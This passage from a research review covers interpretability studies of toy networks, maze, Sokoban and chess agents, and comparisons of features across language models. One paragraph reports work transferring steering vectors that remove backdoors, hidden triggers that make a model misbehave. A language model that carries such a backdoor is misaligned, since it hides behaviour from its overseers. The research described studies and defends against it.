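Every unit in the group therefore depends on two numbers, cos θa + cos θb and sin θa + sin θb. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint in the pizza algorithm, and the points they define fill a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the units depend on four numbers, cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b flattens the torus into the disc.

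In a clock, the points would already lie on a circle at this stage, at positions determined by a+b. The theorem rules this out, but only under the assumption that each unit adds a function of a to a function of b, which produces no products of the two. The team used three sets of measurements to test whether real networks meet this assumption.

They first measured how many dimensions the shapes occupied. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in MLP-Add and in a pizza and a clock that Zhong and colleagues had published. In MLP-Concat, each of four dimensions accounted for about 25%. The published clock therefore had the same disc as the pizza.

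The team also trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded which pair of inputs (a, b) most activated each unit. If a unit's phases are equal, this pair should have a = b. The pairs clustered tightly around a = b in MLP-Add and both kinds of transformer, but spread widely in MLP-Concat. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the two kinds of transformer were about 0.03 apart. MLP-Add was 0.10 to 0.12 from the transformers, and MLP-Concat was 0.17 to 0.29 from the other three. All these differences were statistically significant.

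Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues counted the holes in the shapes for networks with up to three layers. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed cavity. Across 100 seeds for each model, the first-layer shapes mostly matched the table. In later layers, the shapes in MLP-Add and both transformers moved towards a circle, sometimes forming another disc first, while the shape in MLP-Concat went directly from a torus to a circle. The researchers conclude that all four architectures compute the same map, from a torus of input pairs to a circle of answers, through different intermediate steps.

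### How much the unification explains

The evidence against a sharp division between the clock and pizza algorithms is strong for the networks in these experiments. Whether the networks all run the same algorithm depends more on the level of description. Any network that starts with two numbers on circles and ends with their sum on a circle has computed a map from a torus to a circle, so agreement at that level is nearly guaranteed. The finding that networks with ordinary and uniform attention produce the same intermediate disc is more informative, because they could have produced different shapes.

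The two kinds of transformer still differ on the older measures. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied these to their own networks, the two kinds were 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity and 0.21 apart in distance irrelevance, using the same kind of distance measure as before. Neither measure could be used to classify every network correctly, since the two groups overlapped, but the architectures differed in how often they produced each pattern. Some first-layer units in the ordinary transformers also contained a term that depended on a+b, as the clock account predicts. The paper describes learned attention as a weak nonlinearity, so ordinary transformers seem to do a little of the clock's multiplication in attention and the rest in the MLP.

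This may also explain part of the disagreement with Nanda and colleagues, who had found products of sines and cosines in the MLP. They examined MLP units after the nonlinearity, which itself creates such products, whereas McCracken and colleagues examined MLP units before it.

A good fit to one formula is also weak evidence against the other. *Grokking Can Be Steered* generated artificial outputs that followed the pizza formula exactly, and found that the clock's cosine terms explained 81% of their variance. The reverse comparison gave the same figure. In the paper's trained networks, adding pizza terms improved the fit by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for the artificial pizza outputs. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990. By Zhong's criteria, these networks are clearly clocks. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that MLP-Concat also scores high on distance irrelevance,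 so a high score can simply mean that units have different phases for the two inputs.

The unifying papers also say little about Zhong's non-circular networks. Their theorems assume units that follow sine waves, and the December 2025 paper used different training settings from Zhong's, including much weaker weight decay. The common structure therefore covers the solutions most researchers have studied but may not cover every way a transformer can learn to add.

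### Chan's counterexample to architecture independence

On modular addition, a one-layer transformer with four heads used 3 to 5 key frequencies, while a two-layer MLP with a similar number of parameters used up to 50 of the 56 available. Chan, who worked on both the Nanda and the Chughtai papers, took this as an example of a wider pattern in which the mechanisms of small networks, and so the way they generalise, depend greatly on architecture. Chan gave this as a reason to doubt some shard theorists' claim that an agent's values depend relatively little on its architecture.

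McCracken and colleagues suggest a reason for the large number of frequencies. MLPs with one hidden layer use all the available frequencies if they receive each number in one-hot form, as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern in a two-layer network with 1,024 units, which were spread almost evenly over every frequency. Using every frequency gives the largest possible margin between right and wrong answers, as in the modulus-7 example, where every wrong answer scored −0.5. When McCracken and colleagues added a trainable embedding or another hidden layer, the number of frequencies fell sharply.

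Chan's MLP may have been of this shallow, one-hot kind, since 50 is close to the maximum. If so, it differed from the transformer because it lacked an embedding or depth, rather than because it lacked attention. That would make the counterexample less surprising, but it would still be a counterexample, because embeddings and depth are part of a network's architecture. The MLPs that Chughtai and colleagues trained had embeddings and still learned more sets of matrices than the transformers did.

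Whether the unifying results answer Chan therefore depends on what has to stay the same across networks. Both of Chan's networks placed numbers on circles and combined several frequencies, so they probably shared a general method. But in McCracken's abstract algorithm, the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and a network that uses nearly all the available frequencies does not fit that part of the description. A researcher who had studied only the transformer could have predicted the kind of features in the MLP, but would have been wrong about their number by a factor of ten or more.

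Like the bracket results, the counterexample matters more for the extension of the original claim to learned algorithms in general than for the original claim about agents' values. It shows that details of a learned algorithm's mechanism can vary with architecture even when behaviour stays the same.

In the same experiments, the transformers' frequencies changed with the seed. Every update used the whole training set, so the variation came from the starting weights alone and not from the order of the data. Chan mentioned this as a reason to expect difficulty in reliably shaping an agent's values by choosing its rewards and experiences. The analogy is loose, because all frequencies work equally well for this task, while differences between values could matter a great deal.

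### What an exact toy task cannot show about large models

Modular addition has a finite set of inputs, each with one correct output, so two networks with perfect accuracy on the whole set behave identically on every possible input. In the bracket experiments, by contrast, networks that agreed in training gave different outputs for new kinds of string. Experiments on modular addition can therefore reveal differences in mechanism, but not whether such differences would lead large models to behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

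The task may also make convergence unusually likely. Its symmetry makes sines and cosines a natural way to represent the numbers, and weight decay favours simpler solutions over memorised tables. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise without weight decay or some other regularisation. Researchers don't know in advance of any comparable structure in writing a summary or planning a route, so large models might have many more reasonable ways to do these tasks.

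Differences in model size also make it harder to generalise from these experiments. The small transformers solved their task with a single circuit, whereas Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also list the restriction to modular addition as a limitation, although they hope their general strategy will generalise.

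These experiments can refute the claim that all networks converge in every detail, because a few small counterexamples are enough. Convergence among small networks is much weaker evidence that large models also converge. Even with complete access to the weights, a known mathematical solution and as many trained copies as they wanted, researchers disagreed about whether two networks were running the same algorithm.

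## Goals and planning inside reinforcement learning agents

Networks that add numbers have no goals, so they cannot test shard theory on the agents it was meant to describe. The main test on such an agent is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), which Turner supervised. Other researchers have examined the internals of agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, and of a network that plays chess, and found something closer to planning.

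### The maze agent's two goals

Another team had already trained the agent, a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. It sees a picture of a maze and moves one square at a time. In training, it earned a reward whenever it reached a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner therefore earned much the same reward, as with the imaginary agent trained on red doors.

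When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent went to it in some mazes, but in others it ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the route to the cheese branches off from the route to the corner. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese gave an accuracy of 71.4%. A regression on three distances raised this to 82.4%. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese if it was

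- far from the top-right corner in a straight line,
- many steps from the decision square, or
- far from the decision square in a straight line.

If the agent took the best route to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the decision square would not affect its choice, because only the number of steps determines how long the trip takes. Mini and colleagues infer from the effect of this distance that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it. This result is the most shard-like of the behavioural findings, but also the least secure. The agent belongs to a family of 15 networks, each trained with a different size of cheese region, and the team ran the same regression on 13 of them. In all 13, cheese-seeking became less likely as each of the other two distances increased, but the straight-line distance from the decision square had no effect in three networks and the opposite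 effect in one.

### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze. The researchers inspected these channels by eye and found 11 that marked the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, but also something else that affects the agent's choices.

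The effect looks much smaller when averaged over every open square of a maze. Swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese at a random location changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average, compared with 0.88% when the location matched. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The average may understate the channels' importance because it weights a few pivotal squares the same as the rest.

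Changing one of the 32,768 activations at this stage could also redirect the agent. Setting a point in one cheese channel to a high value often made the agent go to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the corner, and the agent sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track its position.

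The steering vectors each worked in only one direction. The team made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the agent's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner worked only when added. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image, so it may have stopped the agent from detecting the cheese without changing its attraction to cheese.

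### How well the agent fits the definition of a shard

Of the three parts of the definition, influence on behaviour has the best support, because changing the cheese channels changes where the agent goes.

The evidence for contextual activation comes mainly from behaviour. The cheese channels appear to mark the cheese even when the agent ignores it. If so, a later part of the network must determine how much the cheese influences the agent. Mini and colleagues did not find that part or a circuit for going to the corner. The network could contain a separate computation for each goal, or a single computation that scores possible destinations by their distance and position. Both would fit the regression. However, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects without interference, which favours separate computations.

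The researchers inferred the role of past reinforcement from the training set-up. An agent that always found its reward in the corner would be expected to be attracted to it, but the team studied only finished networks and did not watch the cheese channels form. The study supports the view that an agent can have several goals that depend on context, and it locates part of the machinery for one of them, but it does not isolate a complete shard.

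### From training history to preferences

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined the link between reinforcement and goals more directly, though only through behaviour. They trained 12 convolutional agents to find one coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained 96 copies of these agents to find a second object. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, testing all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes the agents had never seen.

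The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. The agents still valued features of their first goal after training on the second. A feature that appeared in both goals gained value, but the new feature that accompanied it gained less than it otherwise would have.

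A simple model reproduces these patterns. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training on an object raises those values until the total reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 4, every feature starts at 0, and all features are learned at the same speed:

| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
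| Red cross, then black ring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

After training on the red cross, a black cross is already worth 2, so black and cross share the remaining 2. A black ring is worth nothing at that point, so black gains twice as much from it as from the black cross. Brown and Young's full model also lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. The model was fitted only to agents with one goal, but it correctly predicted the preferences of agents trained on two.

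This supports shard theory's claim that an agent's reinforcement history shapes what it pursues. The support for strong path dependence is weaker. Reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences, but a version of the model that ignored the order did almost as well overall. Shape influenced the agents more than colour did, which Brown and Young attribute to the built-in tendencies of convolutional networks. If they are right, a different architecture could learn different preferences from the same rewards. However, they tested only one architecture and trained each agent with a single seed.

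### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that solves 97.3% of new levels. The agent is a type of recurrent network called a DRC. It has three LSTM layers, whose hidden states are grids that match the board, and it runs through these layers three times before each move. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure.

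The paper defines planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting the result influence what the agent does. To look for plans, the team trained probes on the activations at each square. One probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from where. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Their predictions across the grid usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The team also looked for a simple stored list of the agent's next ten moves, but found little sign of one.

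These routes changed while the agent was choosing a move. They grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and when a route proved impossible the agent often replaced it with a detour. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel bidirectional search, in which a program searches from the start and the goal at once until the two searches meet. They base the comparison on individual examples. In 1,000 episodes, they also made the agent wait five steps before moving, and the decoded plans became more accurate as it waited.

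To check that the agent acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added probe vectors to the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent, or a box, towards the long one. The table gives the share of levels in which the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent's route | Same, random vectors | Box's route | Same, random vectors |
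|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes' vectors did better than the random vectors at every layer, although the random vectors' results varied widely. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra waiting time at about the stage when probes could first decode its plans reliably.

AI systems have since repeated part of this work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI research agents the trained network and asked whether it plans, but withheld the original paper and web access. On average, the group recovered 8.3 of the original paper's 11 findings, doing best on the probing results. It did not discover the bidirectional search. This is modest support at most, because the original paper may have been in the language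 models' training data.

### Other architectures, and the mechanism in detail

Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a DRC agent with one layer that runs nine times per move, and in another with nine layers that run once per move. They also offer preliminary evidence from an agent without recurrence, a 24-block ResNet, which is a convolutional network in which each block adds a correction to its input. Probes for the boxes' routes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's own route up to about the sixteenth. The agent may therefore plan the boxes' routes before its own.

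The ResNet's decoded plans also seemed to grow from both ends, and adding probe vectors to its activations could change its route. But the team showed the plans developing in only four levels, and in two of them the network had no workable plan by its tenth block. The interventions needed vectors four times as strong as the original ones. The evidence suggests that a Sokoban agent can plan without recurrence, but does not yet suggest that it uses the same algorithm.

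The DRC agent's algorithm is now known in much more detail. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a separately trained network of the same design and found that they could read its plans without probes. Of the 96 channels in its hidden states, 59 represent future movements. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent plans to push a box right from that square. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37.

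The network builds a plan in several stages:

1. Its input layers mark the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes and targets.
2. Small sets of weights, called plan-extension kernels, lengthen each route by one square at a time. Some work forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the route, weakening a dead end so that another route can replace it.
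4. If a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

When the team removed the weights through which two directions compete, both routes stayed active, which confirmed the last stage. The team also used their account to predict how to improve the network. On boards larger than those in training, plans faded before they reached the target. A 20% increase in the weights that maintain and extend plans let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, compared with 15 before.

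The agent's preferences also differ slightly from its reward. Training gave it a small penalty for every step, which favours short routes. The agent usually takes short routes, but only because they tend to connect first. When Taufeeque and colleagues planted two unfinished routes in its hidden state, each two squares from completion, it chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. This mismatch is harmless, but it fits shard theory's claim that the reward function is a poor model of what an agent pursues. Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as an example of what Hubinger and colleagues called a mesa-optimiser, a learned algorithm that searches for ways to achieve a goal.

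Four more networks trained with different seeds had the same kinds of channels and extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions. The finding therefore generalises across seeds within one architecture. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a transformer or a ResNet might learn something else. They also cannot explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving it by one square sometimes makes it change its plan needlessly.

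### Look-ahead and habit in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a transformer with a hand-written search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the transformer without the search program and found that its choice of move often depends on internal information about its own move on the following turn. They did not test whether the transformer compares different lines of play, or how it combines look-ahead with simpler rules of thumb.

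*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the seventh move ahead, counting both players' moves, although the signal there was weak. In positions with two good lines, disrupting the squares involved in one often made the network choose the other, so it seems to consider alternatives. But even within this one network, the look-ahead varied with the position. One attention head was very important when the opponent immediately captured the piece that had just moved, and less important in other kinds of puzzle.

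The network can also find the right move and then fail to play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move it would have chosen at each point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The usual tests showed that look-ahead was working in these positions. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played quiet moves instead.

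The later layers gave more and more weight to safe features of a position, such as a well-protected king. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They conclude that a learned habit of playing safe had overridden the result of the look-ahead. The habit is reasonable in most games because few positions reward a sacrifice.

This is close to shard theory's picture, in which several influences compete over one decision. Yet Leela's developers used cross-entropy to train the part of the network that chooses moves, so that it would match the moves the search program had favoured in games against itself. Learned influences can therefore also compete in networks trained without policy gradients, which supports extending the theory to other networks. This training also gave the network examples of good search to imitate, which the Sokoban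 agents did not have.

### Contextual impulses or search

The maze and Sokoban results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers asked different questions. Mini and colleagues studied where the agent was heading, not how it found its way there. Their mazes have branches and dead ends, so the network must determine which branch leads to the cheese, and it may use a form of search. In Sokoban the goal is always the same, and the difficulty is finding a route. An agent's goal could depend on context, and the agent could then plan how to reach it. This is consistent with shard theory, in which shards can influence a planner.

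The stronger of two routes in the Sokoban network suppresses the weaker, which is a kind of bidding. But the routes are alternative ways to reach the same goal, and calling each one a shard would make the term cover almost any computation in which options compete. Search is a more informative description of this agent because it led researchers to the kernels that extend plans and to a change that helped on larger boards. The maze agent's known behaviour is better described as several goals that depend on context, if only because nobody has yet explained its route-finding in similar detail. A description of the chess network needs to include both search and context-dependent goals.

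The task probably accounts for part of the difference. Sokoban penalises mistakes that an agent can avoid only by looking ahead, while the maze agent's training rewarded two goals without distinguishing them. Jenner and colleagues suspect that chess also favours look-ahead unusually strongly. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence that a DRC agent plans in a simplified version of Pac-Man. This suggests that Sokoban is not unique, although Pac-Man also takes place on a grid, which suits the architecture.

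Architecture seems to affect how an agent plans more than whether it plans. The maze agent and the Sokoban ResNet are both deep convolutional networks without recurrence, so the maze agent's design did not obviously prevent it from planning. A recurrent agent can refine a plan by running the same layers again, whereas a ResNet or a transformer must compute each move in a single pass through its layers. Planning can also appear early in training. In the DRC network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, competition between routes emerged within the first 1% of training and grew stronger without changing its form.

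None of these studies varied the task, the architecture and the training separately, so their results cannot show how much each contributes. Researchers could test this directly by training several architectures, with many seeds each, on a game with both an ambiguous goal and a difficult route. They could then check whether agents that choose between goals in the same way also use the same computations to do so.

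## Comparing internal features across trained models

Working out how an agent plans takes detailed analysis of one network at a time. Checking whether two networks represent the same things is much quicker, so most large comparisons between models concern features rather than whole algorithms.

### From neurons to sparse-autoencoder features

Early comparisons matched single neurons. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained image networks with the same architecture from different starting weights, ran them on the same photographs, and paired neurons whose activations rose and fell together. Some neurons had a close counterpart in the other network, but others had none. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, summarise the early work on networks with different starting weights as showing that individual neurons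 rarely match one to one, but populations of neurons span shared subspaces. For example, one network might have one neuron that responds to an object's size and one that responds to its brightness, while a second network has two neurons that each respond to a mixture of size and brightness.

Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed the speculative claim of universality, that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. Their examples included curve detectors, which they found in several image networks. Neurons in language models gave this claim less support. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared neurons in five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. Only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs.

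A network can spread a feature over many neurons, so the models may still have learned the same features despite this low share. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such features. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers could apply this method to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

Researchers can match sparse autoencoder features between two models in two ways. They can run both models on the same text and correlate how strongly the features activate, or they can compare the features' directions. Each feature has a decoder column, the vector that it adds to the reconstruction. The cosine between two columns is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Comparing directions assumes that the two models use the same coordinates, but there is no obvious reason why separately trained models would.

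### Measuring similarity without matching features

Researchers can avoid the problem of coordinates by comparing how two networks arrange a set of inputs. A common method finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each network and counts how many they share:

score(i) = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) is the set of input i's k nearest neighbours in network A, and N_B(i) is the set in network B. Suppose k is 3 and the input is a captioned photograph of a husky. An image network places the photograph nearest to photographs of a wolf, a malamute and a snowy forest, while a language model places the caption nearest to the captions for the wolf, the malamute and a sledge. The networks share two of the three neighbours, so the score for this input is 0.67. The overall score is the average over all inputs.

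Other measures are global: they compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once. The most common is centred kernel alignment, or CKA.

Huh and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour score in two main experiments. In the first, they compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. Models that solved more of a standard set of vision tasks represented photographs more similarly to one another. In the second, they used images and captions from Wikipedia to compare vision models with language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it matched the vision models, although the highest score was the 0.16 mentioned earlier. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

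### The dispute over the Platonic results

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models can look more alike by chance. Greater width can raise similarity scores because measures such as CKA give positive scores even to unrelated representations when vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Greater depth can raise them because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and more pairs of layers mean more chances of a high score. Two models with 20 layers each have 400 such pairs, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

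To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. This gave a threshold, τ, that shuffled data exceeded at most 5% of the time. They then rescaled the real score, s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

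Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images, as Huh and colleagues had. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly represent the same inputs as neighbours, but do not converge on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ both in scale and in what they compare, which makes the contrast harder to interpret.

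Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, challenged the nearest-neighbour result too. With only 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and some may be only loosely related to it. Two models can then agree because the collection contains no closer matches. In a larger collection, a vision model may match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption with one about the same make.

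Koepke and colleagues kept the same test inputs but enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. When they set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. The models therefore agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

On ImageNet photographs, more detailed captions improved agreement between vision and language models only until the captions reached 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of distances, agreement between the two kinds of model remained at 51–58% of that between good vision models. Koepke and colleagues describe the two kinds of model as having overlapping Umwelten, much as Bosch and colleagues do.

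The tendency of more capable language models to be more similar to vision models was also less general than it had seemed. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, this similarity levelled off among the stronger new models. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction.

These criticisms mainly concern models trained on different kinds of data. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection, pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Six language models from different families also agreed closely on how similar the captions within a single ImageNet category were, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for shared representations is therefore much stronger between language models than between language and vision models.

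### Rotations between seeds

Two language models that arrange inputs in nearly the same way may differ mainly in their coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on models with the same architecture but different seeds. The smaller models were two-layer transformers with 104,448 parameters, which tracked three types of bracket and output the nesting depth and whether the string was valid. The larger ones were nine versions of Pythia-70m.

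McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model and applied it to another, measuring success by explained variance. This is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstruction no better than always predicting the average activation. In the small transformers, explained variance was negative at every internal location. In Pythia, it ranged from −2.11 to 0.75.

McCann then ran both models on the same text and found the rotation R that brought their activations closest together:

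R = the rotation that minimises ‖A₂R − A₁‖

where A₁ and A₂ hold the two models' activations, with one row per token. After this rotation, the first model's autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.97 to 0.99 on the small transformers and 0.85 to 0.99 on Pythia.

The rotations looked random. In d dimensions, a random rotation lies at a distance of about √(2d) from the identity matrix, which is 32.00 for Pythia's 512 dimensions. The measured average was 31.99, and a more detailed statistical test also found no difference from random rotations. Training therefore seems to give the residual stream a random orientation.

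The recovery in explained variance is weaker evidence for shared features than it appears. In the small transformers, the autoencoder also reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, as long as the noise had the same mean and covariance as real activations. A rotation could therefore produce a high score by aligning the directions in which activations vary most.

Activation patterns are a better test. McCann checked whether each autoencoder feature responded to the same tokens in two Pythia models. Before rotation, the average correlation was at most 0.075 at any location. After rotation, it was 0.25 to 0.44, and 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. This is evidence that the models share a substantial set of features, but a rotation does not account for all the differences between them.

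The paper also casts doubt on matching features by decoder columns. When McCann trained separate autoencoders on the Pythia models, at least 99% of features in the intermediate layers had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine was over 0.9. This is hard to reconcile with random rotations, which should make the same feature point in unrelated directions. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match would usually have a cosine below 0.2. McCann interprets this to mean that the decoders agree but the encoders, which read the activations, do not. But a decoder has to write in the same coordinates that its encoder reads, so the matches might instead come from how the autoencoders were trained, for example if they started from the same random weights.

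### Reading activations and reading weights

McCann predicts that, after rotation, tools that use activations, such as probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, will transfer better than tools that depend on weights, such as those that try to trace an output to particular weights or components.

The small transformers support the second half of this prediction. McCann aligned each model with a reference model by reordering attention heads and neurons and rotating the residual stream. The outputs were then almost identical, but the weights remained far apart. McCann also used the reference model to predict how much damage removing each of ten components would do in the other models. These predictions had correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69 with the measured effects. McCann's explanation is that many settings of the weights can produce the same activations, so training can divide the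 work between components differently.

An interpretation of a feature may carry over to a model trained from another seed after a single rotation of its activation space, but a claim that a particular attention head is essential needs a new test in each model.

Steering vectors also depend on coordinates. McCann built vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers on one Pythia model, then added them unchanged to the others. They altered the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. These trials show that unrotated vectors can be disruptive, but not that rotating them solves the problem.

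### Carrying steering vectors between model families

Murphy and Brostow did test rotated vectors, and across model families. They gave every word a vector in the model's hidden state: the direction that, averaged over many contexts, most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. If u is the word's vector at the output and J describes how small changes at an earlier layer affect the final layer, the word's vector at the earlier layer is

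v = Jᵀu

They fitted one rotation per pair of models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. A good vector for "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburettor", so they rotated each vector into the other model and compared its effects on 2,499 other words with those of that model's own vector for the same word. Across 56 pairings, the average correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. The best linear map, which could also stretch the space, reached 0.85 and 0.78. A rotation therefore captures most of what a linear map can transfer between these models.

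Some of this similarity probably comes from the output vocabulary. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the layers of ten models with random ones but kept their trained output vectors, the CKA similarity between models fell from 0.78 to 0.57, which is still high. The trained layers therefore account for only part of the score.

The method also worked between language and vision, though in some cases the effects were much weaker. Vectors from four language models made Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, report a new object in the altered half of a picture in 92% of tests. But Qwen3-VL had learned from images paired with text. In image classifiers that had never seen text, the transferred vectors had only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors. About two-thirds of that effect also applied to closely related categories, so much of what transferred was not specific to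 one category. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, models of different modalities would differ only by a rotation, but these classifiers fell well short of that.

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, learned maps between models' activations and used them to transfer steering vectors intended to make models safer. Some vectors made models refuse harmful requests, and others removed backdoors, which are hidden triggers that cause a model to misbehave. Oozeer and colleagues report successful transfers in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and propose using small models to help align larger ones.

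Transfer can also fail almost completely, even within a model family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports tests of steering a model between languages. For Bulgarian and Czech, Gemma-2-2b's own steering vectors achieved accuracies of 0.31 and 0.42, whereas vectors transferred from the larger Gemma-2-9b achieved 0.01 and 0.02. Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in a sample of web text. This pattern is a concern because the features a developer most wants to transfer may be rare, such as signs of an unusual kind of misbehaviour.

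Success rates can also be hard to interpret. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal on all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Transferred vectors succeeded in 71.0% of cases and the models' own vectors in 68.0%, against a baseline of 65.7%. The advantage of transferred vectors was not statistically significant. Since even a model's own vectors barely beat the baseline, the 71.0% is weak evidence of how well transfer works.

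### Probes transfer better than steering vectors

The most direct comparison of the two tools is by Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They used three models from different families, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and fitted maps between them on 12,800 texts unrelated to the concepts they would test. A map from model A to model B has the form

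h_B ≈ M h_A + b

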